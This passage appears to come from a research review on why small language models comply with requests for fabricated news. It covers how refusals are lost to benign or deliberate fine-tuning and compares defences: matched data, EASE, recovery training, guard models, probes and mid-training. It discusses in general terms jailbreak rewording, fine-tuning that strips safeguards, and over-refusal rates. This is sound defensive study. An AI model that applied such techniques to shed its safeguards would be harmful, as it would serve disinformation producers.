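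Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem. A model tends to continue in whatever direction its answer has taken. They found that an answer can turn harmful even after many tokens of refusal, so a longer refusal is not necessarily more likely to hold.

Some readers have also overinterpreted the finding that a few words can make a base model look safe, concluding that safety training only adds a filter to an unchanged model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that researchers have located parts of particular models that help produce refusals, but that this doesn't establish that safety as a whole works like an added filter.

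### How refusals differ by training method

Refusals can also be narrow in that they depend on a few parts of the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that reason about whether a request is safe before deciding whether to comply, and ORPO, a preference method like DPO that does not use a frozen reference copy of the model.

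The table shows how often each model complied with 420 harmful requests, most of them adversarially reworded, and how often it refused 250 harmless requests from XSTest.

| Training | Llama complied | Llama over-refused | Gemma complied | Gemma over-refused | Qwen complied | Qwen over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
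| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary SFT gave the worst result of the three methods on both measures in every model. Training with reasoning looks excellent on these measures, particularly for Gemma, but most of its advantage disappeared on a separate set of 2,000 adversarial requests. Gemma complied with 38.6% of those requests after training with reasoning, versus 44.2% after ordinary SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. For Qwen, reasoning made no significant difference on that set.

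The comparison is less controlled than it sounds, because ORPO's low compliance could come partly from training on far more safety data. The two SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it, apparently all from BeaverTails.

In each layer of a model, the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction associated with refusing. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference was largest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

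The parts of the model that most affected refusal varied with the training method and the model. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT, and it worked against refusing. Training with reasoning made one late MLP dominant, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over all the parts the researchers examined, while training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect under every method.

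The results don't clearly show that refusal is harder to lose when it is spread over many parts of a model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to rewordings such as role-play because their refusal is concentrated in attention heads. But they also report that refusal in Gemma's SFT version was spread evenly, and that version still complied with 31% of the requests.

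The study also included no models with only a few billion parameters, and the researchers didn't train the finished models further to see which refusals survived. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, so small differences between methods mean little.

### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

People often fine-tune small models to summarise documents, answer in another language or match a company's style. This fine-tuning could accidentally damage refusals if they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, because the response in nearly every harmless training example starts by helping. Training on these examples raises the probability of helpful openings in general, which compete with "I cannot".

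Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples and saw the largest changes in the first tokens of its answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Harmless data did less damage. Training on conversation summaries raised the rate to 23.4%, while training on school maths problems raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate barely changed with either dataset. When the researchers limited how far training could shift the first five tokens, which is itself a remedy, the Llama model trained on summaries ended at 3.2%. This is good evidence that changes to the early tokens caused most of the loss of safety in that model.

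*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only about 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. It also notes that toxicity filters won't catch such examples, because they contain no toxic text.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how predictably fine-tuning damages safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which change chance details of training such as the order of examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. These runs and a follow-up experiment produced 150 saved models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, including fake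 news.

Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. But after four passes through Dolly, Llama's compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Randomness in sampling the answers probably explains part of that gap. A developer who trained one model with a proposed safeguard and one without could easily mistake a nine-point difference for an effect of the safeguard.

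In the follow-up, Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in both datasets with ones written by Llama 3.2 1B. Training on those did much less damage, and one pass through the rewritten Dolly even lowered compliance. A simple explanation is that a model already finds its own answers fairly probable, so minimizing the SFT loss on them changes it little.

This study may not show refusals being lost. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to repositories without "Instruct" in their names, where Meta and Mistral AI publish their base models. If the team used base models, there were few trained refusals to lose. Compliance could have risen because the models learned to answer requests at all, which training on a base model's own rambling answers wouldn't teach. The variation between seeds is informative whichever models the team used.

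Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six instruction-tuned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples in English and eight other languages. They tested 357 models in all. The table gives compliance with SORRY-Bench requests in English for the three smallest of the six, before and after one pass through the data.

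| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma's compliance with harmful requests more than doubled whatever the language, Llama's rose less, and Qwen's fell. Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was getting worse rather than safer. As released, Qwen already complied with 83% of the harmful requests, so it had few refusals to lose.

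These figures come from a fairly aggressive training setting. With a gentler one, Gemma's compliance rose to between 37% and 45%, while Llama's compliance after training on English hardly changed, at 35.0%.

The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters generally changed less in English, but a developer who tested only in English could miss the damage. Gemma 3 4B barely changed in English after training on English data, but after training on Portuguese data it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

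Hawkins and colleagues couldn't predict the damage from how far a model's hidden states had moved. In five of the six models, training on English caused the largest internal shift, yet compliance often changed the least. The early-token account plausibly explains why harmless training can weaken refusals, but developers can't use it to predict which combination of model and data will do so. To be safe, they need to repeat the safety test after every round of fine-tuning.

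### Deliberate removal

The same fragility makes refusals easy to remove deliberately. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that further training on a single request for fake news weakened refusals across many categories of harm in 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Users can also find models whose refusals someone else has deliberately removed. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

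Larger open models can lose their refusals too. Fraser and colleagues describe an earlier study in which deliberate fine-tuning left Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters refusing only about 1% of unsafe instructions. Small models are cheaper to retrain, though, and the smallest ones changed most in the study by Hawkins and colleagues.

### Plain requests remain unexplained

Shallow alignment explains how a model can lose a refusal, but not why it complies with a plain request it never began to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused only one of McCutcheon and Brogly's headline requests, so making its refusals harder to lose would have changed almost nothing.

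Kaneko and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between refusals that were missing from the start and refusals lost to adversarial rewording. If rewording never caused a new refusal, Qwen3-4B had already complied with the original wording of about four-fifths of the reworded requests it fulfilled. For Claude 4, the share was closer to three-fifths.

A researcher could check this by applying Qi and colleagues' measurement to three sets of requests: fabricated news, ordinary news writing, and harmful requests that the model reliably refuses. If safety training taught the model to treat fabricated news as harmful, the divergence at the first few tokens should look like the divergence for the refused requests, and otherwise more like that for ordinary news writing.

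## Ways to make refusals broader and more durable

Small models answer most requests for fabricated news, so the most useful remedies make them refuse requests they now answer. Other remedies make existing refusals harder to overcome. Most of the evidence comes from six studies, all of which measure responses to harmful requests in general. None reports in its main results how its remedy changed compliance with requests for fabricated news.

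### Matched requests in many languages

The most direct remedy is to train on the harmful requests missing from the training data, together with legitimate requests that resemble them. Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and language models often refuse to translate or adapt the harmful half. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this by using templates. A model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps, which leaves a text harmless enough to translate. The model then fills the gaps with harmful details, harmless ones, or the names of local groups and institutions, and a different model checks the results. The team used this method to turn 2,500 requests into about 1.8 million in 44 languages.

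They then fine-tuned released models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, and applied DPO to each fine-tuned model using pairs of its own answers. In the table, "matched requests" are harmless requests built from the same templates as the harmful ones. OR-Bench is a separate public test of over-refusal.

| Model and stage | Unsafe answers | Matched requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | School maths score |
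|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 15.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 84.0 |
| after SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 35.7% | 67.9 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, as released | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% | 83.0 |
| after SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 75.6 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% | 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B, as released | 10.3% | 10.3% | 82.6% | 63.3 |
| after SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 27.4% | 50.3 |
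| after SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 34.6% | 51.4 |

SFT cut unsafe answers by 70% to 90%, but it also made all three models refuse more of the matched harmless requests, even though the training data included helpful answers to such requests. DPO reversed nearly all of that increase in Llama but only about a third of it in Olmo, and it left Apertus refusing fewer of these requests than before SFT.

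Llama also refused far more OR-Bench prompts than before, which suggests that matched requests mainly prevent refusals of harmless requests with similar phrasing. Some of the increase may be justified, since Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. The loss in maths is harder to justify. The team suspects that the quality of its general instruction data caused the loss, so another developer might avoid some of it with better data.

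Templates would suit some requests for fabricated news better than others. In a request for a report that a bank has run out of cash, the bank's name can be a blank in the template, and replacing a real bank with an invented one changes the correct response. A request with a false polling date is harder to template because the harm comes from the date being wrong, which the wording doesn't show. Only someone who knows the election calendar can label it.

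The harmless examples also need more checking than the harmful ones. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to review a sample, the experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. Fabricated news would probably cause even more disagreement, since many of its legitimate uses are fictional.

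### Short safety reasoning

A model might also refuse more sensibly if it first worked out what the requested text could do. But reasoning makes answers slower, especially on the phones and laptops where people often run small models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, taught small models to reason about safety only when a request looks like an attempt to get around a refusal. They tested Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, so their results apply more directly to small models than most research on refusals does.

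The training has two phases. In the first, the team took 10,000 plainly harmful requests and had a language model sort them into eight categories, one of which is misinformation and disinformation. A larger "teacher" model received each request with the written policy for its category, reasoned about the policy, and then answered. The team discarded harmful answers and trained the small model on the rest by supervised fine-tuning. The training examples left out the policy text, so the small model had to learn to reason about the policy without seeing it.

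In a trial with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student, reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary models. Smaller reasoning models also worked better than larger ones, perhaps because a small student can't learn from very complex reasoning. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes wrote harmful answers itself. The team chose a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

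After the first phase, the small model reasoned about nearly everything, including harmless questions, so the second phase taught it when to skip this reasoning. Shi and colleagues gave the original small model 10,000 adversarially reworded requests to find which kinds of rewording worked on it. They kept 1,500 requests that it had answered harmfully, and the teacher wrote reasoning and a safe answer for each. They added 1,000 plainly harmful requests with immediate refusals and 1,750 ordinary tasks with immediate answers, then trained the model on the mixture. All of this ran on two data-centre graphics cards with 40 gigabytes of memory each.

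The next table gives compliance rates on two of the team's tests. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 adversarially reworded requests, and WildChat contains 370 malicious requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. "Refusal training" paired the same harmful requests as EASE with direct refusals and no reasoning.

| Model and test | As released | Refusal training | Reasoning every time | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
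| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 42.79% | 23.26% | 11.70% | 6.90% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WildChat | 32.16% | 17.30% | 12.16% | 11.89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WildJailbreak | 46.70% | 18.50% | 11.20% | 5.35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WildChat | 29.19% | 19.46% | 12.97% | 12.16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildJailbreak | 32.50% | 12.73% | 11.10% | 3.35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildChat | 40.27% | 26.12% | 21.89% | 8.38% |

EASE clearly beat refusal training on both tests. Its lead over reasoning every time is less certain. The lead is large on WildJailbreak, but the 1,500 examples in the second phase came from the training half of the same dataset. On WildChat, only Llama improved much over reasoning every time, while the two Qwen models complied with one and three fewer requests out of 370.

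The selective reasoning worked as intended. The models reasoned about 78% to 81% of the WildJailbreak requests, at most 4.5% of a set of plainly harmful ones, and none of the ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday common sense, the EASE models' answers averaged 31 to 35 tokens, against 317 to 340 for models that always reasoned. Scores for knowledge, common sense and maths fell by about one point at most. Shi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, however, so we can't tell from these results whether the models had started refusing satire or fiction.

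As published, EASE could miss fabricated news, because a plain request for a false report looks like an ordinary writing task, and the second phase trains the model to answer such tasks without reasoning. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, makes this worse because it has no general category for fabricated news. Shi and colleagues used it both to find the requests that the small model handled badly and to score the final results, so a fake report about a bank could pass as safe at both stages.

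Reasoning could also increase over-refusal. In one published example, a user who claims to be a novelist requests an intimidating letter addressed to a minority group. The EASE model's reasoning acknowledges that the purpose may be genuine, but the model still refuses. Refusing to write the letter may be right, but a model that tends to refuse even when the purpose may be genuine would also refuse to write a newspaper clipping for a novelist.

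A developer could adapt EASE by adding plain requests for fabricated news to the 10,000 diagnostic prompts and using a judge that flags false news text someone could post unedited. The examples with immediate answers should then include satire, fiction and honest news writing. This seems promising but is untested.

### Teaching a model to turn back

When a model has learned to refuse but the refusal depends on its first few words, a developer can train it to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this with deliberately odd examples, in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. Their loss is

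L = 0.2 × average[−ln P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × average[−ln P(y′ | x′)]

Here x is a harmful request, h₁ to hₖ are the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. The second half of the formula preserves ordinary behaviour, where x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training. k is 0 in half of the harmful examples, which makes them ordinary refusals, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest.

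The model then has many chances to refuse instead of one. If it had a 3% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the first 100 tokens, it would generate all 100 without refusing only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse more reliably, using only 256 harmful examples. When an answer had already begun with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model did so 3% to 5% of the time. Varying the sampling settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of requests before the training and 11.3% after it. The improvement was smaller against automatically generated adversarial wording, with compliance on the same requests falling from 36.5% to 18.4%. In comparisons of general answer quality against an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

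Later tests were less encouraging. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that had gone through this kind of training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it still refused to continue about half the time (47% to 61%, depending on the test set), whereas the ordinary Gemma almost never did. But one automated rewording method succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 92% for the ordinary model. The training increased over-refusal in Llama 2 but not in Gemma 2.

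Recovery training can also act too late to stop fabricated news, because a model that starts refusing after 40 tokens has already written a complete headline. It is better suited to full articles, but even then the user keeps whatever the model wrote before it stopped.

### Checks during the answer and guard models

Other safeguards check the text as the model generates it, without changing the weights. Safety training teaches a model to begin either a refusal or an answer right after the markers that separate the user's request from its response. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the same markers partway through a harmful answer often makes the model switch to a refusal.

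Their software pauses at regular intervals, copies the unfinished answer and adds the markers to the copy. One version lets the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens and looks for a refusal. The other reads the model's hidden state at one of the markers and uses a linear probe to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. If the model refuses or the probe classifies the answer as harmful, the software stops the original answer.

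A guard model is a separate classifier that does a similar job, and the application blocks whatever it flags. A developer can replace the guard without retraining the main model. The table compares both kinds of safeguard on Gemma 2 9B. The first column gives the range over four sets of harmful answers, each cut off after 500 tokens.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers caught | False alarms on XSTest's safe prompts | False alarms on exam-style questions (MMLU) |
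|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, looking for a refusal | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The probe's near-perfect score should be read with caution because the probe may partly have learned to recognise one model's style. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful answers for both training and this test from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to misbehave, while the harmless training examples came from elsewhere. A second test provides stronger evidence because Gemma wrote the harmful answers itself, in response to adversarial rewording. The probe cut the success rate of these attacks from over 50% to about 2%.

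The probe also takes little time and memory to run. Checking a 10,000-token answer took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters needed nearly half a second and 938 megabytes on top of its own weights. Those weights matter on a laptop because, at 16 bits per parameter, they take up 16 gigabytes, more than twice as much as a 3-billion-parameter model the guard might be protecting. Meta's 1-billion-parameter guard is a more realistic choice. Most tests of Any-Depth Alignment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the paper also lists settings for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

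Neither safeguard would catch fabricated news without further work. A guard model needs a category for it. Checking for a refusal can't help if the model never learned to refuse such requests, and Zhang and colleagues found that this method worked less well on models with weaker safety training. The probe might do better if a developer trained it on fabricated articles and honest ones in the same style. Checks also have to run often enough to catch short texts. If they run every 25 tokens, as in the tests of adversarial rewording, the model could finish a short headline before the first check.

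Anyone who controls the weights can leave these safeguards out. A guard model is a separate file, so a user who downloads only the main model never runs it. The probe is also extra software around the model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user can switch it off. These safeguards make sense for a company that puts a small model in its own app or on its own server, where it decides what runs.

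### Safety content before fine-tuning

A developer with access to a base model can also start safety training earlier. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They had the base model write two texts for each of 185,000 prompts, a quarter of which were unsafe. The first was a short document that set out the task, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. The second reasoned from those points to an answer. They used a larger model to filter out poor texts, then trained the base model on about 200 million tokens of the rest, which covered both safety and ordinary tasks such as maths.

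The main benefit appeared after later training. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with and without this extra stage, using either an equal mix of safety and general examples or general examples alone. The table shows average compliance rates on seven safety benchmarks.

| Model | Mixed fine-tuning: without | Mixed fine-tuning: with | General data only: without | General data only: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
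| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.2% | 8.9% | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.8% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.6% | 3.4% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

General ability also improved in all six comparisons. Before any fine-tuning, the extra stage cut compliance from 31.3% to 10.1% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 41.4% to 5.9% in Llama 3.2 3B. The timing seems to matter, because compliance in Qwen3 4B stayed at 22.8% when the team used the same reasoning data for ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 7.5% when they used it for mid-training.

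Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, contain some requests for disinformation, but the averages don't show how the models handled them. Over-refusal appears mainly in an experiment that varied the share of unsafe prompts. With only unsafe prompts, the model complied with no harmful requests, but it refused many more harmless ones and lost general ability. A 25% share of unsafe prompts gave the best balance.

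*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested an even smaller change. Copies of an early version of OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on 49 billion tokens, were given different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After identical SFT, which included refusals, the two refused about equally often. DPO with ordinary preference data meant to improve helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the copy trained on harmful scenarios and critiques.

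Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text came before a stretch of web text instead of after it. Similar protection appeared when the later training was reinforcement learning on arithmetic, and in a second model family, Pythia.

This is a useful finding about how training works, but it isn't much of a remedy yet. The protection shrank to about half a point when Lu and colleagues started from a version of OLMo that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. Keeping the safety text at the original 1% of earlier training would take about 41 billion tokens, and the team's collection had 219 million. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. Scores from a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Much of what survived may therefore have been a tendency to refuse rather than safer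 behaviour.

Two differences between the studies may explain why Zhao and colleagues got a lasting effect from even fewer tokens. Their data may be better at teaching refusals, since much of it consists of requests with reasoned answers in chat format. Their later training was also gentler. They fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, while Lu and colleagues used 100,000 examples followed by 60,000 preference pairs. A test that followed mid-training with as much training as Lu and colleagues used would show how durable its effect is.

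### Protection against retraining

Matched data, EASE, recovery training and mid-training all change the model's weights, so they can protect against an ordinary user who types requests into the developer's original release. A guard model or probe works only in applications that run it.

Fine-tuning a model for an honest purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals. Mid-training is the best-supported protection against this in models below 7 billion parameters. The evidence for recovery training is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained Llama 2 model kept its refusals better than the original did after harmless fine-tuning. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Gemma 2, 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut refusals from 90% to 10% when an answer already contained 100 harmful tokens.

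Honest fine-tuners can also use Qi and colleagues' training method, which limits how much fine-tuning changes the first five tokens of an answer. With this method, Llama 2 complied with only 4.6% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after standard training. On a maths dataset, accuracy was about four points lower than with standard training. Whoever runs the training has to choose this method, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will use standard training instead.

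A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove even for someone who has the weights and is trying to remove it. None of these remedies meets that standard. Recovery training sometimes reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues report that their model remained vulnerable. After harmful training, the probe from Any-Depth Alignment still caught about 90% of harmful answers from Gemma 2 and nearly all of them from Llama 2, which suggests that a model can keep an internal signal of harm after its refusals have gone. The probe would help a company that hosts models its customers have fine-tuned, but it can't stop someone from running the model at home without it.

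The studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues mainly tested whether refusals survive ordinary later training, which is easier than surviving deliberate attempts to remove them. Lu and colleagues also mention Vaccine, a 2024 method that trains a model's hidden states to stay stable under harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine addresses the right problem, but such a method has to withstand people who know about it and can change the data, the number of steps and the learning rate until an attack works.

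Tamper resistance is also unusually hard to achieve for fabricated news. For weapons, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or remove it afterwards, so that someone who strips out the refusals still gets little of use. A false report about a bank requires no special knowledge, and a model that couldn't write one probably couldn't write a true report either.

Even a perfect method would cover only new releases. Older models would remain available, including versions whose refusals have already been removed. A team with little money should therefore concentrate on ordinary users and people who fine-tune in good faith.

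### An order of work for a small team

The steps below are for a team that is releasing an instruction-tuned model of 1 to 8 billion parameters and can rent one or two data-centre graphics cards.

1. Test the model on plain requests for fabricated news and on matched legitimate ones before training anything. Most of the harmful requests shouldn't call the result fake news, because Kaneko and colleagues found that small models refuse far more often when a request does. If the model already refuses plain requests, go to step 4.

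2. Fine-tune on a few hundred matched pairs mixed with general instructions. Manacá learned to refuse from a few hundred harmful requests, so this is affordable. The evidence that such data works for refusals in general is good, but whether it works for fabricated news is an open question. Leaving one subject out of the training data, such as banks, and testing on it afterwards would show whether the model has learned more than the examples.

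3. If the model now refuses too many legitimate requests, apply DPO to answers it has written itself. This worked well for Llama and Apertus in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests and only partly for Olmo. Measure over-refusal on requests that don't come from the training templates, and check maths and general ability too.

4. Add recovery examples that start with part of a fabricated article and turn into a refusal. A few hundred may be enough, and they cost almost nothing once the team has the articles. The evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and is mixed, so keep this step only if the team's own tests show a gain.

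5. If adversarially reworded requests still succeed, try EASE with a judge that recognises fabricated news. Its results come from models of the right size, and the training fits on two graphics cards. It belongs after the cheaper steps because it needs a teacher model, a written policy and a good deal of checking.

6. If the team also ships an app, add a small guard model or a probe. Give it a description or examples of fabricated news, and run a final check when the answer ends so that short headlines don't slip through.

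7. Save mid-training for the next version, since it starts from the base model and the team would have to repeat the fine-tuning. One pass over 200 million tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model should take roughly five hours on a single A100, a common data-centre card, assuming it runs at 40% of its peak speed. Generating and filtering the data would probably cost more than the training.

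## How much a small model's compliance adds to disinformation

A small model that writes a fake bank report adds only the harm that the user wouldn't have done after a refusal. Some users would have given up, while others would have written the report themselves, copied an old rumour or asked another model. A compliance rate doesn't measure this added harm, so a developer can't tell from the rate alone how much effort the problem deserves.

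### The case that it adds little

False text was cheap before language models could generate it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. It also describes Russia's Internet Research Agency, where 400 people produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 US election. Campaigns that don't want to pay writers can post one message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that this works partly because people find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly.

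An operation also needs accounts, websites and people who will repeat its stories, and a text model supplies none of them. X announced in August 2026 that it had found a bot farm of around 200,000 accounts, according to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026).

A user refused by one model can try others, and even the large commercial models complied with about half of the standard requests in JailNewsBench. A small model also has little price advantage. Williams and colleagues calculate that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from human writers and 30 cents a month through Google's Gemini service. Running a small model on the user's own PC could bring the cost close to zero, but that would save at most another 30 cents a month.

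### The case that it adds something

Apart from any savings, a model on the operator's own computer offers privacy and access that no company can cut off. Cheap generation may also bring in new operators. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, who believes generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. He was speaking of generative AI in general, not of small models.

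A model can also write in languages that nobody on the team speaks. The evidence that tailoring text to individual readers makes it more persuasive is weaker. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untailored ones.

Distribution could also become less of a bottleneck. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which ten AI agents promoted an invented candidate to forty others playing ordinary users. The ten agents could coordinate without human direction, but because the audience was also AI, the simulation can't show whether people would have believed or shared their posts.

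### Whether small models write well enough

Kaneko and colleagues scored every article that got past their refusal check on eight measures, each from 0 to 4. The measures include how far the article departs from the real report, how closely it resembles professional news, how widely it could do harm and how strongly it urges readers to act. Across all versions of the requests, the small models averaged 2.1 to 2.5, the larger open models 2.2 to 2.8 and the commercial models 2.6 to 3.5.

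Those averages leave out refusals. We can estimate the harm per request by counting each refusal as 0, which is the same as multiplying the average score by the compliance rate. The table does this for the standard requests, which describe the fabrication without calling it fake news.

| Model | Average score of articles written | Compliance rate | Score per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 69.2% | 1.5 |
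| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 65.8% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 2.5 | 67.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 62.9% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.2 | 60.6% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 2.4 | 64.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.9 | 51.2% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.1 | 49.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude 4 | 2.7 | 47.3% | 1.3 |

On this rough measure, the small models are about as harmful as the commercial ones, because they comply more often but write milder articles. Someone who keeps trying until a model complies would still get a more harmful article from a commercial model.

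The scores have serious limits. The three commercial models also judged the articles, so they may have favoured their own style. Their rankings agreed fairly well with human readers' rankings (a correlation of 0.68), but the readers seem to have compared articles from two versions of the request, not from different models. The average score also combines qualities that may work against each other. A wildly biased article with a call to action scores as more harmful, but a careful reader may find it less believable.

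Williams and colleagues recruited 2,340 participants in the UK and showed each of them text from one model mixed with human writing, including the openings of news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies. The participants guessed which items a person had written. The table gives the odds that they mistook a model's text for human writing, relative to the odds for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

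| Model | Odds relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 3.49 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3.19 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 2.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.47 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.30 |
| GPT-4 | 2.22 |

The small models did about as well as GPT-4, and Gemma did so even though some of its items were refusals, which are easy to spot. The news items were only two sentences long, so the study doesn't test whether a small model can keep a whole article consistent. Ten of the 13 models did worst on false claims about a local voting date, and the other three did worst on false claims about a member of Parliament.

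Persuasion may not require a large model. Williams and colleagues cite a test of 24 models in which the larger ones were only slightly more persuasive, and their advantage came from writing more coherently and staying on topic. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues tested articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the articles were persuasive. These results weaken the argument that small models write too badly to matter.

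The headline study is less informative about quality than it looks. McCutcheon and Brogly ran two classifiers on their 28,000 headlines. They had trained both on mostly human-written headlines to separate low-quality from high-quality news, not to detect machine writing. The quality labels came from experts' ratings of the websites that published the headlines. They counted a classifier as correct when it rated a headline from an over-the-top prompt as low quality or one from a believable prompt as high quality.

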